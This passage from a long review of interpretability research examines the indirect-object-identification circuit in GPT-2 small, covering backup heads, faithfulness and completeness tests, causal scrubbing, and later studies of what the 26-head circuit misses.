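Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven fitted a straight line with a clear slope, and all seven slopes were negative. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13. Negative head 11.10 fitted only after they also controlled 10.7, when its slope nearly quadrupled. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that the two negative heads partly stand in for each other, so once 10.7 has suppressed a name, 11.10 has less left to suppress.

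The result explains 10.7 better than it explains the backups. Heads 10.1 and 10.6, two of the four that most resemble Name Movers, showed no measurable response. The experiment also couldn't test 9.0 and 9.7, because changes to other heads in layer 9 don't reach them. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their data show a smooth response but don't prove that it is exactly linear. Still, together with the steady increase in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the result is good evidence that these heads respond to the strength of a signal, which an ablation changes drastically, rather than detecting damage and then switching on.

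### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models on IOI, ablating enough name-retrieving heads in each to remove 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, later changes restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the ablation had removed. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost.

One reason is that the larger model had less copy suppression to release. Copy-suppressing heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model, but only 0.2 in the 12B model. The overall backup response was also weaker, but still present. Other attention heads in the 12B model added a net 0.07 logits after a somewhat larger ablation, and preventing the most helpful of them from responding increased the loss by 0.30 logits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that in larger models the helpful responses may be spread over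 more heads and partly cancelled by others, but they haven't tested this.

Ablation may therefore be more trustworthy in some larger models than in GPT-2 small, at least for this task. McGrath and colleagues found 70% compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model, which is a reason not to generalise, though they ablated whole layers and studied factual recall.

### Why would training produce this?

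McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations for the negative heads but call all three speculative. The heads might keep the model from being overconfident, since confident wrong answers are penalized heavily in training. They might correct earlier heads that copy too readily. Or they might counteract GPT-2's tendency to predict the current token again, which arises because the model uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. The third explanation can't account for the negative heads in the Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

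Gupta and colleagues' results give some support to the second explanation. In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell, as if later heads were correcting an overshoot. In the two largest, it peaked only at the end, and those models had little copy suppression. During training, the overshoot and the suppression broadly rose and fell together, but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

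Correction of this kind may be common even in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), including IOI co-author Jacob Steinhardt, found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this can't explain the backups in the IOI circuit. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively attribute the exceptions to dropout. If they are right, dropout discourages at least one kind of correction between layers, whereas Wang and colleagues had suspected that it encouraged compensation.

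## How complete did the authors find their own circuit?

The backup heads showed that the search could miss heads that contribute to the task, so Wang and colleagues also tested the finished circuit as a whole against three criteria. Faithfulness means the circuit performs as well as the full model, completeness means it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimality means it contains nothing else. The circuit did fairly well on all three but failed the hardest test of completeness.

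All three criteria use the same measurement. Let *M* be the full model and *C* a circuit. *F*(*C*) is the average logit difference over IOI sentences when the researchers replace the output of every head outside *C* with its mean over the ABC sentences. The MLPs stay intact, so each score reflects the chosen heads together with all of the model's MLPs.

### Faithfulness

The faithfulness score is the gap between the model and the circuit, so a smaller score is better:

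|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|

The full model's logit difference between the right name and the wrong one averages 3.56. The 26-head circuit scores 0.46 lower, a 13% shortfall that gives the often quoted figure of 87%. These scores correspond to odds for the right name of about 22 to 1 in the circuit and about 35 to 1 in the full model.

The paper's appendix implies a lower figure. One entry in its table of minimality results gives the circuit's score with no heads removed as 2.62, which would be 74% of the model's. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The table may come from a different run of the experiment.

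### Completeness

A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits, *C*₁ and *C*₂, and combines their results with a logical OR. Suppose the score is 3 if at least one circuit works and 0 if neither does. *C*₁ alone scores 3, the same as the model, so its faithfulness gap is zero even though the model also uses *C*₂.

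Removing the same components from both the circuit and the model exposes the omission. Without *C*₁, nothing remains of the proposed circuit and it scores 0, while the model still has *C*₂ and scores 3. Completeness therefore requires that for every subset *K* of the circuit, the incompleteness score

|*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)|

is small, where the backslash means "without". If *K* is empty, this is just the faithfulness gap, so a complete circuit is also faithful.

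A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test individually. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets, then each class of heads, and finally subsets from a greedy search for large gaps.

They described the gaps for the random subsets and the classes as small, and took this as a sign that the circuit was complete. But at least one gap may not have been very small. With the three Name Movers ablated, the model still scored about 3.4, while the minimality table gives 2.11 for the circuit without them, a difference of about 1.3. Some of that difference could be due to the table's lower starting point.

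The greedy search gave a much worse result. It starts with an empty *K*, and in each round it draws ten of the remaining heads at random and adds to *K* the one whose removal changes the circuit's score most. The researchers ran it ten times and kept the subsets with the largest gaps between circuit and model. The largest gap was 3.09, almost as big as the model's preference for Mary.

In the worst case found, the circuit and the model disagree by 3.09, which is 87% of 3.56. For a complete circuit, this percentage would be close to zero. The faithfulness figure is also 87%, by coincidence, but it measures the share of the model's performance that the circuit reproduces, so higher is better.

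The subsets from the greedy search mixed heads from several classes. One consisted of Negative Name Mover 10.7, Induction Head 5.5 and both Previous Token Heads. This made it hard to tell what the circuit was missing, and Wang and colleagues left the question open. The search may also have missed subsets with larger gaps. The paper's text describes it as maximising the gap, but the printed procedure picks heads by their effect on the circuit alone and compares the results with the model only afterwards.

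Completeness is a very strict requirement, since a circuit fails it if even one subset among 67 million is bad, and the model never runs with these heads missing in normal use. But a gap of 3.09 is too large for a few minor omissions to explain. The model presumably had other ways of predicting the right name that the circuit lacked.

### Minimality

A circuit of all 144 heads would be faithful and complete but would explain very little. Minimality guards against this by requiring that for each head *v* in the circuit there is some set *K* of other heads for which the score

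|*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)|

is high. In other words, once *K* is gone, removing *v* as well must make a clear difference. The OR example shows why *K* is necessary. While *C*₂ works, removing a piece of *C*₁ changes nothing, but once *C*₂ is gone, the same piece is essential.

For most heads, Wang and colleagues took *K* from the same class as *v*, and for the others they chose it more carefully. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's logit difference. Duplicate Token Head 0.1 changed the score by 1.30, or 37%, while backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 changed it by 0.04.

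This test is much easier to pass than completeness, because each head needs only one favourable *K* and a change in either direction counts. For example, removing Name Mover 9.6 after 9.9 and 10.0 had been removed raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, although this head normally copies the right name. So the results are good evidence that most of the 26 heads affect the task, but weak evidence for the heads near 1%.

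### A smaller circuit with a better score

Wang and colleagues also tested a "naive" circuit of 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit. It contained the three Name Movers, the four S-Inhibition Heads, and two heads each from the Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token classes, but no backup, negative or fuzzy heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, which means it achieved 97% of the model's performance, compared with 87% for the full circuit.

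The smaller circuit probably scores better because the effects of its omissions cancel out. Removing both Negative Name Movers from the full circuit raised its score to 4.07, above the model's, so omitting them can offset the loss of heads that help.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) uses the negative heads to illustrate a general problem with testing explanations. A model may have components that suppress a simple rule, such as copying names, when the rule would give the wrong answer. On a dataset where the rule always works, these components only hurt performance. A researcher who ignores them will overestimate how much the rule contributes, and may not notice that other helpful components are missing from the explanation.

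The two circuits performed differently on the easier completeness tests. When the same random subsets or whole classes of heads were removed from both the model and the naive circuit, the model often scored much higher. For example, removing the Name Movers leaves the naive circuit with no heads that copy names, while the full model still has its backups. But the greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits, so the 13 extra heads gave no clear advantage on the hardest test.

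### Misleading the model by repeating Mary

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would make mistakes. If the model picks Mary by ruling out repeated names, repeating "Mary" should lead it to make errors. They inserted a short sentence about her, such as "Mary had a good day", between the clause that introduces the two names and the clause where John gives her something. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about John.

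| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Subject preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard IOI | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence itself didn't cause the errors, since the model did slightly better when that sentence was about John. The normal error rate depends somewhat on the sentences. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* ran the model on all roughly 9 million sentences that fit the original BABA templates, in which the subject's name comes first, and found that the model preferred the subject in 1.348% of them. That is about twice the rate in the table but far below 23.4%.

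The prediction was right about the direction of the effect, but GPT-2 small still preferred Mary more than three-quarters of the time. A model that only discarded repeated names would have no reason to prefer her, because both names are repeated in these sentences. Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand what happens here. The S-Inhibition Heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern that couldn't occur in the sentences they had used to find the circuit.

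The researchers concede that someone could have found such simple sentences without the circuit, but knowing it let one of them do so in only about an hour.

### What the researchers said was missing

Wang and colleagues say they don't understand the attention patterns of the S-Inhibition Heads or the effects of MLPs and layer normalisation. They also note that GPT-2 small is orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of the time. In GPT-2 medium, as in GPT-2 small, they found that only a few heads affected the logits directly, but some of these didn't attend to either name, so the larger model may do the task in a more complicated way.

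The researchers also had no good explanation for why the model's logit difference varied so much between sentences, with a standard deviation of roughly 30 to 40% of its mean. They thought the model probably uses a slightly different circuit for each template, and that they had found the one most active across the whole set. The meaning of the words could also matter. For example, "a dog" is a plausible recipient if Elizabeth gives someone a bone, but a person's name is more likely if she gives a kiss.

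The researchers called their approach "streetlight interpretability" because they had chosen IOI largely for being a clear-cut task that they expected to be able to explain. They thought it was probably unrepresentative of how hard other behaviours would be to explain. They suspected that most language model behaviours come from large numbers of heuristics spread across many components. If so, success on IOI doesn't tell us much about how often this kind of analysis would work.

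The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. The program chairs asked for a stronger discussion of its limitations, and for better support or more modest wording for some of its claims. One reviewer objected that the paper defined the task as completing the sentence with "Mary", but its experiments measured only whether the model ranked Mary above John.

The same reviewer questioned using an average logit difference to compare the circuit with the model. The faithfulness score compares two averages, so a circuit that overshoots the model on half the sentences and undershoots it on the other half can get a perfect score. The average is still a reasonable measure of how well the circuit does the task overall, but it doesn't show whether the circuit behaves like the model on each sentence.

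In the abstract on the conference's website, Wang and colleagues still describe IOI as a task that "requires logical reasoning". They leave this phrase out of the version in which they count 26 heads. That is an improvement, since picking the name that occurs only once takes very little reasoning.

### Causal scrubbing

By the time the researchers presented the work, they thought a newer method, causal scrubbing, was a more robust way to validate a circuit. Their colleagues at Redwood had developed it partly in response to the IOI project.

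Causal scrubbing starts from a precise hypothesis about which parts of a model matter and what each represents. It then replaces activations in every way that, according to the hypothesis, shouldn't affect the result. For example, if a Duplicate Token Head matters only because it signals that a name is repeated, its output on any other sentence with a repeated name should work equally well. If a component doesn't matter, its output on a random sentence should work too. The method works back from the output to the input, making all these replacements in the same run, and then measures how much of the model's performance remains.

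Mean ablation replaces a component's output with an average, which the component may never produce. Redwood Research argues that this tests whether the model can do without the component's normal variation, whereas the hypothesis is usually that the component carries no information relevant to the task. Substituting the component's activation from another real input keeps that variation but breaks its link with the right answer.

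Variengien, one of the IOI authors, later applied a simple version of the method to the circuit. He ran the correct sentence through every path in the circuit, and a sentence with the same template but random names through every other path. When he allowed the circuit's paths to pass through any MLP, the average logit difference was 1.85, about 50% of the original. When he allowed only direct connections between the circuit's heads, except for some of their inputs, 22% remained. In both versions, the standard deviation across the 100 examples was larger than the average.

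He gave two reasons why these figures are so much lower than 87%. First, random names do more damage than an average because they supply wrong information as well as removing the right information. Second, causal scrubbing tests specific paths, while the faithfulness test keeps or removes whole heads, so a Name Mover can still read the output of any earlier head in the circuit, even through a connection that the explanation doesn't include.

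Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than he had believed based on the faithfulness score, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but that many other paths also matter and nobody could describe them briefly. He also said he didn't really know how to interpret the percentages.

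One of the *Causal Scrubbing* authors also admitted, in comments a few months later, that they had been wrong to think the meaning of such percentages was clear. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote both *Causal Scrubbing* and the IOI paper, later called the IOI results mediocre and said that causal scrubbing was part of the reason Redwood stopped working on interpretability.

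## What did later tests show the circuit to be missing?

Wang and colleagues learned from the greedy search that their circuit was incomplete, but not what it lacked. Later researchers ran harder tests and found three kinds of fault. The circuit leaves out computations that the model uses, including some that matter most in the sentences the model gets wrong. It also contains connections that make almost no difference. Finally, its faithfulness score depends so much on the test procedure that the procedure itself causes some of the gaps between circuit and model.

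### How much does the score depend on the test?

The 87% score, which is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the model's, comes from one way of running the test. Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads by replacing their outputs with averages over about seven reference sentences per template, and left each of the circuit's heads intact only at its listed position. Miller and colleagues varied choices like these and recomputed the score. They also compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found no two the same.

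| Change to the procedure | Effect on the circuit's score |
| --- | --- |
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Take replacement values from a single sentence with unrelated names instead of an average | Lower, though not significantly so when ablating connections |
| Don't distinguish between token positions | Lower |
| Average over more reference sentences | Higher |
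| Test BABA sentences instead of ABBA | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | Much higher |

The choice between ablating heads and ablating connections matters most for judging the explanation, because the circuit is partly a claim about which heads send information to which, and ablating whole heads doesn't test that claim. The test closest to what Wang and colleagues proposed ablates every connection outside the circuit, treating each token position separately. The median score on this test was well over 100%.

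A score above 100% is still a mismatch, because the circuit favors Mary more strongly than the model does. The test has therefore removed something that normally weakens that preference. Copy suppression is one candidate, since an edge-level test blocks the connection from the Name Movers to head 10.7 unless it is included in the circuit, but Miller and colleagues didn't look for the cause.

The order of averaging can change the result substantially. Suppose the model scores 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit scores 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues' method averages the scores first, giving 2.25 for the model and 2 for the circuit, so the circuit's score is 89% of the model's. Dividing the scores for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%.

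Sentences on which the model has almost no preference can dominate the second calculation. A few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Averaging first therefore seems more sensible, but it hides how much the sentences differ. The middle half of the individual scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual sentences. The ICLR reviewer had raised this problem with comparing averages.

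Some of the sensitivity is unavoidable because the replacement values help define the task. With mean ablation, the circuit only has to select the right name, but with zero ablation it would also have to predict that a name comes next.

Miller and colleagues showed that whether a connection counts as necessary can depend on how researchers remove it. They used a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew because a compiler had written it into the weights. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. It is essential if researchers replace its value with zero, but unnecessary if they replace it with the value from another input. Both results are correct, because the first replacement removes the position information and the second leaves it unchanged.

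The 87% is therefore a reasonable measure of how much of the average preference for Mary remains when the heads outside the circuit produce average output, but not of the share of the mechanism that Wang and colleagues had found.

### Which connections could the circuit do without?

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) used statistical tests instead of the single score. They tested a version of the circuit defined by its connections, or edges, and replaced everything outside it with values from a sentence with different names. The circuit failed all three of their strict tests.

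Shi and colleagues tested whether the circuit performs as well as the model. If it does, each should have the higher logit difference on about half of the sentences, and they allowed anything from 40% to 60%. The circuit had the higher one on only 24%. They took their replacement values from single sentences and didn't distinguish between token positions. Both choices tend to lower the circuit's score, which helps explain how it could do this badly despite a median score above 100%.

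Another test removes the circuit and scores the rest of the model on each sentence. If the circuit contains the whole mechanism for the task, these scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. The two were related (p = 0.01), so the rest of the model still contains some information relevant to the task. Because the test detects a relationship of any size, the result doesn't show that a large part of the mechanism lies outside the circuit.

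The third test is for unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the newly added edges, and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this 10,000 times to learn how large a change to expect from removing an edge that presumably does nothing. Removing some of the circuit's own edges had no larger effect than that. Starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% of the circuit's edges without much loss of faithfulness.

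The result means that the wiring diagram includes more connections than it needs. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head in the circuit has some effect, because a head can matter even if several of its connections don't.

Shi and colleagues applied these three tests to six circuits. Only two passed all three, and a compiler had written both into a model's weights. The four that researchers had found in trained models each failed at least one. The IOI circuit did better on an easier test, which compared it with 100 random circuits built by adding random paths from the model's input to its output. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Random circuits that large include most of the important edges, but leaving out the few others evidently does a lot of harm. So Wang and colleagues had clearly picked out edges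 that matter, although their circuit is imperfect.

Removing the circuit also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. But it did more damage than replacing the entire model's activations, which makes little sense if damage measures importance. This result disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zeros as the replacement values. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge the circuit, especially when the replacement values come from other sentences.

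### What happens when Mary appears twice?

Wang and colleagues had tried to mislead the model by mentioning Mary again, but they didn't run the circuit on those sentences. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran it on such sentences in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In one set of 200 sentences, they inserted a remark such as "Mary was happy" before the clause in which John gives her something. In another set, they inserted two remarks, so that Mary's name appeared three times and John's twice.

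Since both names are now repeated, one might expect the circuit to do worse than the model. Instead it did better:

| Mentions of Mary | Model's logit difference | Original circuit's | Circuit's with added connections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

With three mentions, the circuit's preference for Mary was about two and a half times the model's. Nainani and colleagues traced this stronger preference to the ablation rather than to an ability to generalise.

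The circuit includes the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads only at S2, the second "John". At every other position, the test replaces their outputs with averages over sentences in which no name repeats. This does little harm in the original sentences, because John is the only repeated name. In the new sentences, the full model also produces a signal that the second "Mary" is a repeat, but the replacement removes it. The S-Inhibition Heads then receive a repeat signal for John but not for Mary. They shift the Name Movers' attention away from John as usual, and the circuit produces the right answer.

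In effect, the researcher has specified which name the circuit should rule out. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking". It was clearest in S-Inhibition Head 8.6. In the full model, this head attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the circuit it gives John more than twice as much attention as Mary. The effect began in Duplicate Token Head 3.0 and continued through Induction Heads 5.5 and 5.9.

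S-Inhibition Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may partly explain why the model usually still prefers Mary. It remains unclear why these heads favour John when both names are repeated.

If the circuit's logit difference is too high because the mark is missing, restoring the mark should lower it towards the model's. Nainani and colleagues added ten connections that let the Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads process the second "Mary" as they process the second "John". The logit difference fell from 2.72 to 1.62, compared with 2.12 for the model. Adding ten more connections for the third "Mary" lowered it from 3.17 to 0.97, compared with 1.23 for the model. The repaired circuit's logit difference is more than a fifth below the model's in both cases, but it now changes in the same direction as the model's when "Mary" is mentioned more often.

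When Nainani and colleagues repeated the path-patching search on the new sentences, the same Name Movers and S-Inhibition Heads stood out, and no new heads had a large enough effect to be added. The repaired circuits use all 26 original heads and all 110 original connections, partly because they were built by adding to the original circuit. But the search covered every head in the model, and its results support the view that the heads do the same jobs when the sentence changes.

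How the model chooses between two repeated names is less clear. The model did better when Mary's name came first in the sentence, and Previous Token Head 2.2 attended much more to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues suggest that this head helps determine which name the model suppresses, but they left a full explanation to later work.

### One circuit or several?

Wang and colleagues had guessed that the circuit varies slightly between templates, but their averages couldn't show this. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence by finding the signals from earlier components that made each attention head involved attend where it did. They then grouped the sentences by how similar their circuits were. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clean groups, ABBA and BABA,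 and the 15 wordings made no clear difference within either group. In Pythia-160M, the wording mattered more.

The two groups share many heads and signals, but Name Mover 9.9 receives very different input in each. In a BABA sentence such as "Jack and Kelly … Jack", the indirect object is the second of the two names. Several heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 responds to that signal. In an ABBA sentence the indirect object comes first, so the signal would mark the wrong name, and head 9.9 relies on more general signals about sentence structure. This agrees with Kissane and colleagues' finding that one path promotes Mary in BABA sentences but suppresses John in ABBA ones.

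A language model wrote and graded the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive but not conclusive. The split into two groups is the stronger result because it doesn't depend on the descriptions.

Larger changes to the sentences break more of the circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of the task that differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter, for example by involving three people instead of two. They used an automated method to find a circuit for each variant, then paired the variants and tested whether each one's circuit worked on the other. In GPT-2 small, the circuits transferred in only one direction for six of the seven pairs, and in neither direction for the remaining pair.

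These tests limit what anyone can conclude from the 26-head circuit, although they didn't examine that circuit. They can also be reconciled with Nainani and colleagues' result, because the model could use the same heads in all these sentences but connect them differently. A circuit defined by connections would then transfer badly, even though the heads themselves would still transfer.

A high score on a mixed dataset wouldn't reveal such differences. Rai and colleagues showed this with an extreme case in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They looked for one circuit on an even mixture of two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. The circuit they found recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the box task. A circuit found on addition alone was useless for the box task, so the mixed circuit presumably contained two separate mechanisms.

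Very different subgraphs can succeed on the same IOI sentences. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used training to select a set of GPT-2's connections that could do the task while everything else output zero. They then selected a second set the same way, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. Both sets gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every test sentence. One set had 1,158 connections and the other had 1,289, but they shared only 96.

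Chen and colleagues distinguish this from the backup heads. They argue that the intact model already contains many circuits for the task, but their evidence doesn't show that. Removing the first selection from the model lowered accuracy to 46%, even though more than 90% of the second selection remained. The second selection therefore works alone but not alongside the rest of the model. It may be a way to get the right answer from GPT-2's weights that the intact model doesn't use. The experiment does show that a circuit's good performance in isolation can't establish that it is the only circuit or the one the model relies on.

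### Where does the circuit fail on ordinary sentences?

An average can also hide a few very bad cases. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the ordinary IOI sentences on which the circuit and the model disagree most. They measured disagreement as the KL divergence between the two full next-token probability distributions, which is zero when the distributions are identical. They took replacement values for everything outside the circuit from a run of the model on a second sentence with three different names.

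A later test compared the circuit's output with the full model's on a million pairs of sentences. When both sentences in a pair had the same place and object, the mean divergence between the outputs was 0.59, and 99% of pairs were below 2.49. The worst reached 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In one of the worst cases, Stephen and Jacob had fun at a house and Jacob gave a necklace to someone. The model's top prediction was "Stephen", but the circuit's was "Jacob", more than six logits ahead of the next token, or odds of several hundred to one. In all ten of the worst cases listed, the circuit repeated the subject's name while the model got the answer right.

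The circuit did much worse when the second sentence also had a different place and object. The mean divergence rose to 5.15 and the maximum to 14.64. In the ten worst pairs of this kind, the circuit usually predicted "them" where the model predicted the right name. In Wang and colleagues' explanation, none of the heads use the place or the object, so changing them shouldn't matter. But unlike the logit difference, the divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so some of the damage could be to the model's general predictions about what comes next rather than to its choice between the names.

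The circuit did especially badly on prompts with romantic objects such as "kiss" and "necklace". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts, but their examples don't settle this. Seven of the ten worst cases with matching objects involved a kiss or a necklace, but two involved a basketball. In all ten, the characters "had a lot of fun" somewhere, so the wording of the template may also matter. The dataset had only eight objects, which makes it hard to separate the effect of romance from the effects of those words' other properties.

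Still, the pattern suggests that the model's choice of name depends on what John is giving. The circuit has no component for this.

### Does the circuit make the same mistakes as the model?

The clearest evidence about missing parts comes from sentences that the model gets wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 IOI sentences, and GPT-2 small ranked the subject's name above the correct one in 884 of them (0.9%). They then measured how often the circuit's answer matched the model's, separately for all 884 errors and for 10,000 of the other sentences, using three kinds of replacement value.

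| Replacement for heads outside the circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over sentences with three unrelated names | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Value from one such sentence | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Constants trained to match the model's output | About 100% | 10.0% |

With mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used, the circuit gets the right answer on about 85% of the sentences that the model gets wrong. These sentences are too rare to affect an overall score much. When the sentences the model gets right and those it gets wrong are weighted by how common they are, the circuit agrees with the model about 98.8% of the time, but a rule that always picks the indirect object would agree with the model 99.1% of the time. So overall agreement can't show that the circuit captures anything beyond the right answer.

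The model's preference tends to be weak when it makes an error, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit could reverse it. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues matched 805 of the errors with correct answers on which the model's preference was about equally weak. The circuit still agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct answers, against 14.8% of the errors. It therefore has some ability to distinguish the two kinds of case, but not much, since it picked the subject in about 5% of the cases that the model got right and 15% of those that it got wrong.

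Using values from single sentences gives a better figure for errors, 40.6%, but the circuit then also makes mistakes on nearly 9% of the sentences the model gets right. Among close calls, the circuit picked the subject in about 29% of the cases the model got right and 40% of those it got wrong. So a good part of the apparent improvement comes from the circuit making more mistakes overall.

Circuits found by automated methods had the same weakness. Under mean ablation, the best of them reproduced 41.7% of the model's errors, even though its search was designed to match the model's whole output, not just the right answer.

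Zhang and colleagues then looked for heads that would restore the errors when added to the circuit. They considered every head in the model at 25 kinds of position, which gave 3,574 possible additions. They used an automatic search to choose additions that reproduced more errors without losing many correct answers. The final version added 63 heads at particular positions to the original 26.

The researchers tested the extended circuit on 26,000 sentences not used in the search. The model got 225 of these wrong. The original circuit reproduced 14.2% of the errors and the extended one 75.1%, or 137 more. Agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%, a loss of 106 sentences. In a further sample of 5,200 sentences, this agreement fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the half point the researchers had been willing to accept.

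One control was to shift the original circuit's output towards the subject's name until it lost the same number of correct answers. This reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. Another control used random extensions with a similar structure, which reproduced between 17% and 41%, with a median of 29%. So adding almost any heads helps a little, perhaps because it makes the circuit more like the full model, but the chosen heads help far more.

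### Two influences that the circuit leaves out

Zhang and colleagues traced how the added heads cause the 137 recovered errors, and found two routes. One starts from the object. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly prefers "Courtney", and the original circuit prefers "Sara". The mistake arises in the extended circuit as follows:

1. Added heads carry information from the word "bone" to later parts of the computation.
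2. This information changes the queries of the S-Inhibition Heads, and so changes what they read at the second "Courtney".
3. The S-Inhibition Heads send a different signal to the Name Movers, which attend more to "Courtney".
4. The Name Movers copy "Courtney", just as they copy any name they attend to.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues inserted the changed signal from the S-Inhibition Heads into the original circuit. The original circuit then made the same mistake as the model in 120 of the 137 sentences. Its own Name Movers could therefore already produce the wrong answer when they received the changed signal.

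They also replaced the information from the object's position with what it would have been if the word had been "snack", and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. This restored the right answer in 107 of the 137 sentences. When they prevented the S-Inhibition Heads from responding to the change, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared, so most of the object's influence goes through these heads, but not all of it. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect comes from the meaning of "bone" or from how often the word occurs in similar sentences.

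This helps explain why the original search missed the route. Wang and colleagues patched the S-Inhibition Heads' queries and found no significant effect, but their altered sentences changed the names and kept the object. A head that carries information about the object would have had much the same output in both versions. Averaging across sentences would have hidden the effect further, since it is usually too small to change the answer.

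The other route starts from the indirect object's name. The extended circuit restores five heads in the model's first layer at the position of that name: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10. Two of these, 0.1 and 0.10, were already in the circuit as Duplicate Token Heads, but only at S2. Together with later MLPs, the five heads change the name's representation and therefore the keys that the Name Movers compute from it. In one example sentence, the Name Movers then retrieved less of the correct name, "Katie", and the Negative Name Movers retrieved more of it. Both changes favoured the subject, "Vanessa".

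Inserting only these changed keys into the original circuit reproduced the model's mistake in 35 of the 137 sentences. Changing the keys at other positions reproduced none of the mistakes. The object's influence therefore seems to matter in many more errors (120), although some sentences must involve both effects, since the two counts add up to more than 137.

This is an example of what Wang and colleagues could miss by not searching the Name Movers' keys. Some names may be easier for the model to retrieve than others for reasons unrelated to which name occurs twice.

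These results fill in part of what the circuit lacks, but the extended circuit has more than three times as many parts, and Zhang and colleagues explain only a few of them. It still fails to reproduce 56 of the 225 errors. The researchers also consider matching a model's errors a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation, since a circuit could make the same mistakes for different reasons.

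The circuit misses fewer than 1% of sentences, which may not seem serious to someone who wants to know how GPT-2 small usually gets the answer right. It's a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to use a circuit to find out why a model fails, because this circuit usually gives the right answer when the model gets it wrong. The object and the individual names presumably also affect the model's output on sentences it gets right, but too weakly to change the answer. If so, they might account for some of the variation in logit difference between sentences that Wang and colleagues couldn't explain, but Zhang and colleagues traced these effects only in the errors.

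## What does an account in terms of attention heads leave out?

The 26 heads don't do the task alone. When Wang and colleagues found and tested the circuit, they never altered the model's embeddings, MLPs or layer normalisation, so every score for the circuit measures the 26 heads together with all 12 MLPs. They also treated each head as a unit, although one head can do several things at once. Later researchers split heads into smaller parts. Their results mostly support the original account of which heads send information to which, but revise its description of that information.

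### How much do the MLPs do?

In early tests, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well when they ablated any single MLP except the first. When they ablated all eleven later MLPs together, the model could no longer do the task. They left a closer study of the MLPs to future work.

The claim that 26 heads perform the task is therefore true only if the MLPs' contribution is assumed. The evidence supports the claim that these heads account for most of the model's choice between the two names when its other parts work normally.

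It's less clear what the eleven MLPs contribute. They might share a job, so that the model can lose any one of them but not all. Or they might do nothing specific to names, but removing all eleven at once might change the residual stream so much that later heads can't read it. The ablations fit both explanations. Variengien's causal scrubbing test gives some reason to think the MLPs matter for communication between heads, since the circuit did much worse when few of its paths could pass through them.

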